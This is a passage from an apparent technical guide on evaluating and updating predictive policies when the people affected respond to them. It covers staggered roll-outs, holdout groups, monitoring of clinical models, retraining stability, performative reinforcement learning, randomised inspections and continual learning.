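An agency that has decided to adopt a policy everywhere can still learn from a staggered roll-out. Suppose 40 districts adopt the new ranking in four groups of ten, six months apart, in an order chosen by lottery. Until the last group starts, the inspectorate can compare districts that have the policy with districts still waiting. This comparison removes the effect of outside changes, such as a recession, as long as they affect both sets of districts equally.

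Introducing the policy to districts in stages is often easier to defend than leaving some out for good, and many agencies already introduce policies gradually. It takes little extra time, but the comparison gets less precise as the number of waiting districts shrinks. It also ends after 18 months, so if factories took two years to respond, the inspectorate would have no districts left to compare them with. Analysts should compare each new group with districts that are still waiting rather than those that started earlier, which may still be responding.

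### Holding back a group

An agency can permanently exclude a small random group from the policy instead of delaying it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) recommends this for medical risk scores. Its main example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. If the score works, women at high risk take aspirin and fewer of them fall ill. A new score based on their records would then underestimate the danger for similar women.

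To avoid this, the hospital would choose some women at random and not calculate a score for them. Their doctors would treat them as they did before the score existed, and analysts would fit the next version of the score to these women's records. Using women who received a score but no aspirin would not be enough, because most of them would have had low scores. The hospital can also test for a response by comparing the unscored group's outcomes with everyone else's.

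The group should be neither too small nor too large. Suppose each woman in it loses one unit of benefit, and every other woman loses 10/n units through wrong predictions from a score based on n women. For a population of 100,000, the total loss is as follows.

| Women held back | Cost to them | Cost to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
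| 10,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 10,090 |

Holding back 1% of the population is the best choice here. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study the harder case in which the true risks drift and the hospital must keep updating the score. They prove that total costs need to grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. At that rate, a population eight times as large has four times the total cost and half the cost per person.

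Withholding a useful score from some patients is ethically awkward because doctors have good reason to think those patients will do worse, whereas in a typical drug trial they do not know which group will do better. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines the practice in terms of doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and treating them fairly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving everyone the score can be the less ethical choice, because the score then becomes less accurate for everyone. That argument is strong when risks drift and the score strongly affects treatment. It is weaker if analysts can correct the score another way, or if a mistake could kill someone in the group without the score.

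A policy can still affect a held-back group through interference. If a clinic uses the score to fill its appointments with high-risk patients, patients without a score may have to wait longer. Factories that the inspectorate leaves out of its new ranking may still hear about it from their neighbours.

### What to monitor in a clinic

A hospital that cannot randomise anything has to rely on its ordinary records. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, study how to do this for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who see a high prediction may arrange a follow-up appointment within five days.

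Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return if nobody got a follow-up. Doctors arrange follow-ups for the 60 sickest, whose risk would otherwise have been 50%. The remaining 40 patients have a risk of 25%. If the hospital looks only at flagged patients without a follow-up, it sees a quarter of them return and may wrongly conclude that the model has deteriorated, when the rate is lower because doctors sensibly gave follow-ups to the sickest patients. The opposite error occurs among patients the model rates as low-risk. Doctors arrange follow-ups for the few who worry them, so the return rate among the rest makes the model look better than it is.

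Feng and colleagues compare three measures that a hospital could monitor after adjusting for doctors' decisions.

| What the hospital monitors | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model's high-risk and low-risk labels are right overall | Easy to interpret | Can hide a decline in one group of patients |
| How often the labels are right within chosen groups | Reveals a decline in those groups | Needs more data at the start and may miss a decline in other groups |
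| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Usually detected a decline soonest | Harder to interpret, and may reflect a fault the model always had |

In the simulations, the model suddenly became less accurate after 500 patients. Monitoring without any adjustment raised the alarm fastest when the decline affected everyone, partly because the model had appeared to get worse as soon as doctors started using it. In other cases, unadjusted monitoring was one of the slowest methods.

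Randomising treatment sped up detection when the decline affected patients with a follow-up, the less common treatment, because it produced more of them, but it slowed detection when the decline affected patients without one. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable for this hospital to use ordinary records to monitor whether predictions are too extreme. This requires the records to include everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, which the hospital cannot verify.

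Frequent checks also need a stricter threshold. If a hospital ran 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a model that was working perfectly, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Feng and colleagues therefore set their threshold to keep the chance of any false alarm over 4,000 patients at 10%.

These methods measure whether the model is still accurate once the hospital accounts for the effects of treatment. To find out whether using the model makes patients healthier, the hospital would have to compare patients, wards or periods with and without it.

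### Choosing a test

The right test depends on how quickly people respond, how many separate units the agency has and what it can ethically assign at random.

| Speed of response | Units available | What the agency may randomise | Suitable test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if the agency can wait for outcomes | Thousands of people or sites that do not affect each other | Each prediction | Random predictions | Some people get predictions that do not suit them |
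| Fast, and not yet settled | A steady stream of cases | Each prediction, even if it is probably wrong | Checkerboard | Deliberate mistakes and a risk of false alarms |
| Hours or days | One city or platform | The policy in each period | Switching on and off | Unusable data after each switch |
| Months or years | Many separate areas | Which areas get the policy | Randomising areas | Far more people or sites, and a long wait |
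| Months, but shorter than the roll-out | Dozens of areas | Only the order in which areas start | Staggered roll-out | No comparison after the last area starts |
| Months or years | A large population with little interference | Which small group goes without | Held-back group | Lost benefit for that group |
| Any | Any | Nothing | Adjusted monitoring, with data that do not depend on the policy | Assumptions that the agency cannot check |

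If an agency covers only one city and the response takes years to appear, no option in this table works well. The agency can still use the option in the last row, but it is unlikely to get a firm answer.

### Reading a null result

A response may exist even when a test finds no significant effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the number of cases available. An agency should work out before the test whether its break-even response lies in such a region. If it does, the agency cannot use a null result to settle whether to keep the policy.

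The earlier staff-shortage example had this problem, because its range for the response included both zero and the break-even response of 0.21% a week. If the true response had been exactly 0.21%, the comparison would have had a 25% chance of detecting it. Doubling the number of sites would have raised that chance to 44%. Extending the test from 26 weeks to a year would have raised it to about 96%, because the response accumulates and the sites record more injuries. A longer test can therefore be much better than a larger one when the response builds up over time, but it leaves sites unvisited for longer.

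As before deployment, the agency can keep the static optimum if the whole range lies below the break-even response, whether or not the range includes zero. Both a null result and a statistically significant one, such as an interval from 0.05% to 0.15% a week, can meet this condition.

The conclusion applies only to the kinds of response the test could have detected. Randomising visits to individual factories cannot rule out a response to the policy's announcement, and a three-month test cannot rule out one that takes a year. A test in ten districts may also miss a response that appears only when the policy covers the whole country and trade associations start advising their members about it.

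Some responses are important but practically impossible to detect. In the earlier calculation for OSHA, a rise of about 0.5% in injuries at uninspected workplaces would cancel the gain from better targeting. Detecting a rise that small with 80% power would require more than 600,000 injuries in each group, or about 23,000 workplaces followed for five years, even if chance variation in the counts were the only source of error. A study of 1,000 workplaces would almost certainly find nothing significant, whether or not the new rule was doing any good.

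## Choosing what to do about a response

Agencies often have to act before a test gives them a clear answer. They have five main options, which they can combine.

| Option | What it needs | What it fixes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the static policy | A limit on the possible loss | Nothing, but it avoids the cost of change | The loss grows while nobody is checking |
| Retrain repeatedly | Fresh records and a fairly weak response | Out-of-date data | It settles on a poor policy or never settles |
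| Model the response and optimise through it | Experiments with several policies | Out-of-date data and the policy's own influence | A wrong model leads to a wrong policy |
| Randomise | Draws that nobody can predict | Evasion by people who can move | It wastes visits if nobody moves |
| Keep learning in deployment | A reliable measure of success that arrives quickly | Continuing change from several causes | It can become unstable and is hard to audit |

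### Keeping the static policy

It makes sense to keep a policy that is no longer the best if replacing it would do more harm than good. In the two-site example, a response of 0.3% a week is above the break-even point, and "always A" misses about 1.2 more incidents than alternation in the first year. But if the extra travel needed to alternate meant that the inspector made two fewer visits a year, she would miss almost two more incidents as a result, so "always A" would still be the better choice.

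That would change in the second year, when "always A" would miss almost ten more incidents than alternation. An agency that keeps its policy should therefore set a date to review it, and decide in advance what rate at B would make it switch.

### Retraining until the policy settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove a theorem about when retraining settles. The theorem uses three constants:

- ε is the response strength. If two policies differ by x, the data they produce differ by at most εx. The measure of difference is the *earth mover's distance*, the least average distance that the points in one set of data would have to move to match the other set.
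- γ is again the least curvature of the loss on fixed data.
- β is the most by which the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data or the policy.

Let G(θ) be the policy that retraining produces from the data under policy θ. For any two policies θ and θ′,

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θ − θ′|.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable policy θₛ. Starting from θ₀, retraining comes within a distance δ of it after

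ln(|θ₀ − θₛ|/δ) / (1 − εβ/γ)

rounds. The reasoning is as follows:

1. If the policy changes by x, the data move by at most εx.
2. The slope of the loss at the old best policy was zero, and it now changes by at most βεx.
3. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, moving the policy by at most βεx/γ brings the slope back to zero.
4. Each change in the policy is therefore at most εβ/γ times the one before. If this ratio is below 1, the changes shrink towards nothing.

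In the earlier inflation example, the government chose 2%, then 2.4%, then 2.48%. The second increase was a fifth of the first, a ratio of 0.2. At that ratio, the remaining increases add up to 0.02 points and the process ends at 2.5%. An agency can estimate the ratio from its own successive choices without knowing the three constants, although noisy data make this harder. If the ratio is 0.3, four rounds remove 99% of the initial distance. If it is 0.9, this takes 44 rounds, or 44 years for an inspectorate that re-ranks its factories annually.

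When ε is γ/β or more, retraining may never settle. In an example from Miller and colleagues, publishing a forecast θ moves the average outcome to εθ. If ε is 1.2, a first forecast of 1 leads to an average outcome of 1.2, which becomes the next forecast, and the one after that is 1.44. The tenth revision is about 6.2, although a forecast of zero would have been right on average from the start. If ε is −1.2, the forecasts swing from 1 to −1.2 to 1.44. Moving only halfway to each new estimate stops these swings, because the forecast shrinks to a tenth of its previous size each time. When ε is +1.2, the forecast still grows by 10% a round with half-steps.

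The theorem assumes unlimited data. For a finite number of records, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that the policy gets close to the stable one, and only if ε is below γ/2β. The number of records their proof requires rises steeply with the number of variables per record. With ten variables, halving the permitted distance from the stable policy requires about 1,000 times as many records.

Data that the policy does not affect can help retraining settle. *Partially Performative Prediction* treats each period's data as a mixture in which at least a share α comes from an outside source. The limit on ε then rises to γ/[(1 − α)β]. If 40% of the forecaster's data came from such a source, each change would be 0.72 times the last instead of 1.2 times, and the forecasts would settle.

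But if the outside source drifts, the stable policy drifts with it, and retraining always lags behind. In the paper's simulations, based on credit records, a larger outside share increased the excess loss when the outside source jumped at random every round, and reduced it when the source stayed the same.

Some problems have no stable policy, such as the earlier traffic forecast, where any forecast below ½ causes a jam and any other forecast prevents one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that a random mixture of policies can still be stable, however the data respond. In the traffic case, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and ½ sees a jam half the time, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on those data. The agency can find a stable mixture with any learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best single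 policy in hindsight.

A process that settles may still settle on a poor policy. By the earlier bound, the stable policy is at most 2Lε/γ from the response-aware optimum. In the coin example, L (the loss's greatest sensitivity to the data) and γ are both 2. At a response strength ε of 0.1, the bound is therefore 0.2, while the actual distance is 0.028. At a strength of 0.3, the bound is 0.6 and the distance is 0.214. Since the policy can only range from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.6 rules out very little.

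How well retraining works also depends on which feature of the data responds to the policy. According to *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024), retraining works in a simple regression problem if the policy shifts only the average of the data, but falls short of the best policy if the policy also changes their spread. In an example from Miller and colleagues, outcomes average 10 whatever the forecast, but their standard deviation equals the forecast. Retraining settles on a forecast of 10, with an average squared error of 100. A forecast of 5 is too low by 5 on average, but it halves the error to 50 because the outcomes vary less.

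### Modelling the response

To find the response-aware optimum, Miller and colleagues propose learning the response by experiment and then optimising. Their main version assumes that a record z equals z₀ + μθ, where z₀ is what the record would be without a response and μ is the unknown effect of the policy θ. It has four steps:

1. Deploy n randomly chosen policies and collect a record under each.
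2. Estimate μ by regressing the records on the policies.
3. Collect another n records with θ set to zero, where the model implies no response.
4. For each candidate policy, shift these records by the estimated μ times θ. Choose the policy with the lowest average loss on the shifted records.

A shop could set a price in a similar way. In the earlier example, it lost 8 sales for each extra pound, and the best price of £11.25 brought in £1,012.50. If the shop estimated from experiments that it would lose 7 sales per pound, it would charge £12.14 and make about £1,006, which is almost as good. If it estimated 5, it would charge £15 and make £900, the same as if it had ignored the response.

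Modelling the response can work even when retraining fails. In the forecasting example with ε at 1.2, the true objective still has a single minimum, at zero, and a forecaster who had estimated ε could choose it directly.

The method also needs less data than general trial and error. If a policy has d adjustable settings and the agency will accept a shortfall of Δ, the number of records the method needs grows in proportion to d/Δ, compared with roughly d²/Δ² for trial and error. In a simulation of loan applicants who alter their applications, the two-stage method needed only a few thousand records, while trial and error had not fully settled after a million. Two gradual forms of retraining produced significantly less accurate models. But the simulated applicants responded exactly as the method assumes, so this test is a poor guide to how the method would perform if its model of the response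 were wrong.

The first stage is also impractical when people respond slowly. If factories take two years to adjust to a new policy, an inspectorate cannot try hundreds of random ones.

*Partially Performative Prediction* analyses an approach that needs no model of the response and allows for changes the policy doesn't cause. The agency divides the population in half, gives each half a slightly different policy, and moves the policy towards whichever version did better. If the true objective has only one local minimum and the best policy doesn't change, the average shortfall from that policy over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If the best policy does change, the guarantee weakens with the size of the change. The two halves must also not affect each other, which would rule out dividing a city's drivers this way.

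### Planning a sequence of decisions

In the examples so far, the agency chooses a policy and the data settle into a stable pattern. But an inspector's visits also change the conditions she finds later. Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions like these. It usually models them with a set of states (such as the condition of each factory), a set of actions (such as which factory to visit), the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward.

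This model includes the effect of a visit on a factory, but it assumes that a factory in a given condition reacts to a visit the same way under every policy. A manager who expects an inspector every week may react differently from one who expects none for years. *Performative reinforcement learning*, which Debmalya Mandal and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the probabilities and rewards depend on the policy.

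Their algorithm learns how the environment behaves under the current policy, finds the best policy for that environment, deploys it and repeats. They proved that the algorithm reaches a stable policy if the probabilities and rewards change only gradually with the policy, and if the objective includes a strong enough *regulariser*, here a penalty for concentrating on a few combinations of state and action. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* describes how later researchers extended the approach to environments that adjust slowly, to large numbers of states and to corrupted data. All of them still aimed for stable policies.

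The same 2025 paper gives an algorithm for finding the response-aware optimum. It deploys pairs of slightly different policies and compares their results to estimate the slope of the true objective, including the response. It then moves part of the way towards the policy that this slope favours most, while keeping every action's probability above a minimum. The proof requires four conditions:

- The probabilities and rewards change gradually with the policy.
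- Their rates of change also vary gradually.
- Every state occurs with at least some minimum frequency under every policy.
- The regulariser, in this case a bonus for random choices, is strong enough to outweigh the response.

Under these conditions, any policy that cannot be improved by following the slope is the best one. The fourth condition can make the policy more random than the agency would otherwise want, because the algorithm optimises the objective with the bonus included, and a stronger response requires a larger bonus. If the bonus is too small, the policy may fall short of the best one, and the guaranteed limit on that shortfall grows with the strength of the response and the number of states.

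Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what is possible with mixtures of policies when the environment can react abruptly, drawing one policy from the mixture at the start of each run. A mixture is *globally stable* if no single policy would do better in the environments that the mixture produces. *Local stability* is a weaker condition that weights possible improvements in each state by how often that state occurs under the current policies. A mixture can therefore be locally stable even if there is a better policy that would spend most of its time in states that are now rare.

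Mandal's algorithm approaches local stability without assuming anything about how the environment responds. Global stability is harder to reach. In one of his examples, a mixture is perfectly stable locally but no mixture is close to stable globally. If there is a limit on how far the transition probabilities can differ between policies, a second algorithm gets close to global stability, but a gap remains however long it runs.

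The guaranteed upper bound on that gap can be too large to be useful. Suppose each period counts 10% less than the one before and the reward is at most 1 per period, so the total cannot exceed 10. Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee allows a gap of 900 times the limit on the transition probabilities. The guarantee is therefore useful only if that limit is around 1% or less. Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable if the algorithm learns only from the runs it observes.

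He assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn, not to the odds of drawing it. Factory managers usually can't see the draw, so they respond to the odds, which makes random inspections useful.

### Keeping the schedule unpredictable

A simple game shows why a random inspection schedule can beat every predictable one. Suppose a firm does one dangerous job each week, at either site A or site B. An inspector can visit one site a week and prevents any harm there. If she is not present, the job does 1.0 unit of harm at A or 0.9 at B, and the firm gains as much as the public loses.

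If the firm can predict her visits, it uses the site she isn't visiting. "Always A" then allows 0.9 units of harm a week, and alternation allows an average of 0.95. No predictable schedule can reduce the harm below 0.9, because one site is always unvisited and the harm there is at least 0.9.

Now suppose the inspector visits A with probability p, and the firm knows p but not where she will go that week. The expected harm is 1 − p if the firm chooses A and 0.9p if it chooses B. The firm picks the larger, so the inspector should make them equal:

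1 − p = 0.9p, which gives p = 0.526.

The expected harm is then 0.474 a week, little more than half of that under the best predictable schedule. In general, if the harm is a at one site and b at the other, the expected harm under the best random schedule is ab/(a + b). This is always less than the smaller of a and b, which is the harm under the best predictable schedule.

The advantage is greater if the firm also pays a penalty when the inspector catches it. Under a predictable schedule the firm never gets caught, so no penalty, however large, has any effect. Suppose the penalty is 1.0 and the inspector visits A 51% of the time. The firm's expected gain is 0.49 × 1.0 − 0.51 × 1.0 = −0.02 at A and 0.51 × 0.9 − 0.49 × 1.0 = −0.03 at B, so it does best to give up the dangerous job. The inspector can deter the firm in this way whenever the penalty is greater than √(ab), which is about 0.95 here.

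Randomising misses more incidents than "always A" when incidents cannot move. If A has 1.0 incidents a week and B has 0.9 whatever the inspector does, the 52.6% schedule misses 0.947 a week, compared with 0.9 under "always A". If some incidents can move and others cannot, the random schedule is better when the movable harm is more than a ninth as large as the fixed harm. An inspectorate may therefore want to randomise even if it thinks most violations would stay where they are.

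The game assumes that the firm knows the odds of inspection but cannot learn the result of the draw beforehand. If inspectors gave sites advance notice, the random schedule would become predictable again. The unpredictable visits in Chile worked better than predictable ones, but some sellers still hid their fish. No schedule can catch a violation that the inspector cannot see. An inspectorate can make the draw easier to audit by publishing the odds in advance and the results afterwards.

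### Learning without a stopping date

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many reinforcement-learning systems should never stop learning. Their argument covers systems that still receive a measure of success after deployment but cannot find the best policy because their environment is too complex. Such environments can change because of the system's own actions, outside events, new goals or situations that never arose in training. A fixed policy then gets worse until somebody retrains it, while *continual reinforcement learning* keeps adapting the policy.

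Cursor Tab suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect responses and deploy an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reported that the updated model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft also began updating its system for matching drivers with passengers as results came in. Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

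These results make a good case for learning from deployment, but a weaker one for doing so continually. They do not separate the benefit of constant updates from the benefit of a better method, and updating a model every two hours is not very different from retraining it frequently. Continual learning also does not necessarily account for how the environment responds. Cursor's objective counts only the reward from the current suggestion, so it leaves out how suggestions might change the code that programmers write later. Lyft's system estimates the value of where each match leaves the driver, so it can count some of its own effects.

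The main arguments against continual learning are that it is expensive, unstable and hard to audit. The agency has to build a fast connection between results and updates, and monitor the system for as long as it runs. If the measure is faulty, the system can learn the wrong policy, as in the attention simulation, where the scoring favoured policies that left incidents to find. If the environment responds slowly, the system may learn from misleading early results, such as those "always A" would produce in its first ten weeks.

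Auditors can test a fixed policy thoroughly before anyone uses it, but a system that changes every two hours goes through more than 4,000 versions a year. Someone who challenges a decision needs to know which version made it. Lyft's developers acknowledged that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies can also become unsafe as the world changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the system behaves unexpectedly. This is a good argument against leaving a policy unchanged for years, but an agency can also keep its policy current by having staff test and approve each update.

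They suggest three questions for deciding whether a system needs continual learning. Does it keep receiving a measure of success? Does it get worse if nobody intervenes? Is periodic retraining costly, slow or inadequate? All three answers may be yes for an online platform, but probably not for an inspectorate, because re-ranking factories once a year costs little and injury records arrive too slowly to guide daily updates.

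### The objection that this steers people

An agency that includes people's responses in its optimisation chooses its policy partly for how it will change them. Critics may object that a forecaster should describe the world, not push it towards whatever is easiest to forecast. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecaster can push the world that way even when nobody intends it.

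They study forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a drug will cure a patient. As in the coin example, a forecaster who takes the response into account can lower the average squared error by pushing the outcome's actual chance towards 0% or 100%, which makes the outcome less random.

The table applies their formulas to two cases in which past data suggest a 70% chance. In the first, people who expect a drug to work are more likely to recover, because of the placebo effect. In the second, drivers who hear that road A will probably be quieter switch to it, making it busier. The response has a strength of 0.2 in both cases but acts in opposite directions.

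| Forecast | Drug: forecast chance | Drug: actual chance | Road: forecast chance | Road: actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Stable | 70.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Response-aware optimum | 76.7% | 71.3% | 61.4% | 63.7% |

For the drug, the response-aware forecast overstates the chance of a cure by more than five percentage points. At a response strength of 0.4, it would put the chance of a cure at 100% when the actual chance was 82%. Tsoy and colleagues point out that the stronger placebo effect helps patients, but that overstated forecasts could make it harder to find the best drug.

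The usual reply is that ignoring the response doesn't avoid influencing people. The road forecast that ignores it changes the actual chance by 8 points and is less accurate than the response-aware forecast, which changes it by 6.3. Whether the change is harmful depends on the setting. Spreading traffic more evenly between two roads may be good, and an inspectorate wants managers to repair their machines.

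This is a good reply to the claim that an agency can avoid influencing people by not modelling the response. It does not justify the exaggerated drug forecast, whose only advantage is a lower squared error. An agency can avoid such exaggeration by requiring its forecasts to be accurate after people have responded to them, which means choosing the stable forecast. For the drug, this raises the average squared error by only about 1%. When the policy is a decision instead of a forecast, the agency can choose an objective such as injuries prevented, and should tell the people affected what it is trying to change.

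The analysis covers only yes-or-no outcomes and responses that grow in proportion to the forecast. The reply is also weaker when the agency updates its forecasts faster than people can react. If drivers respond strongly against the forecast, the response-aware forecasts can then swing between extremes and send traffic back and forth between the roads.

### From diagnosis to option

| What the agency has found | What to do |
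|---|---|
| Only the recording has changed | Correct the measurement before choosing any of the five options |
| The likely loss is smaller than the cost of change | Keep the static policy and set a review date |
| Conditions are drifting for outside reasons | Retrain on recent data |
| People respond, and each retraining changes the policy less than the last | Keep retraining, but check whether a response-aware policy would do much better |
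| Retraining swings back and forth | Make smaller changes, or model the response |
| The response is strong, and the agency can safely try several policies | Model the response, and test the chosen policy before relying on it |
| People move or hide to avoid checks they can predict | Randomise among the places where checks do the most good, and look for hidden violations |
| Conditions change constantly, results arrive quickly and mistakes are easy to reverse | Consider continual learning, with monitoring and a fallback policy |
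| The response could cause serious harm before anyone could measure it | Choose a policy that does acceptably well across the whole plausible range of responses |
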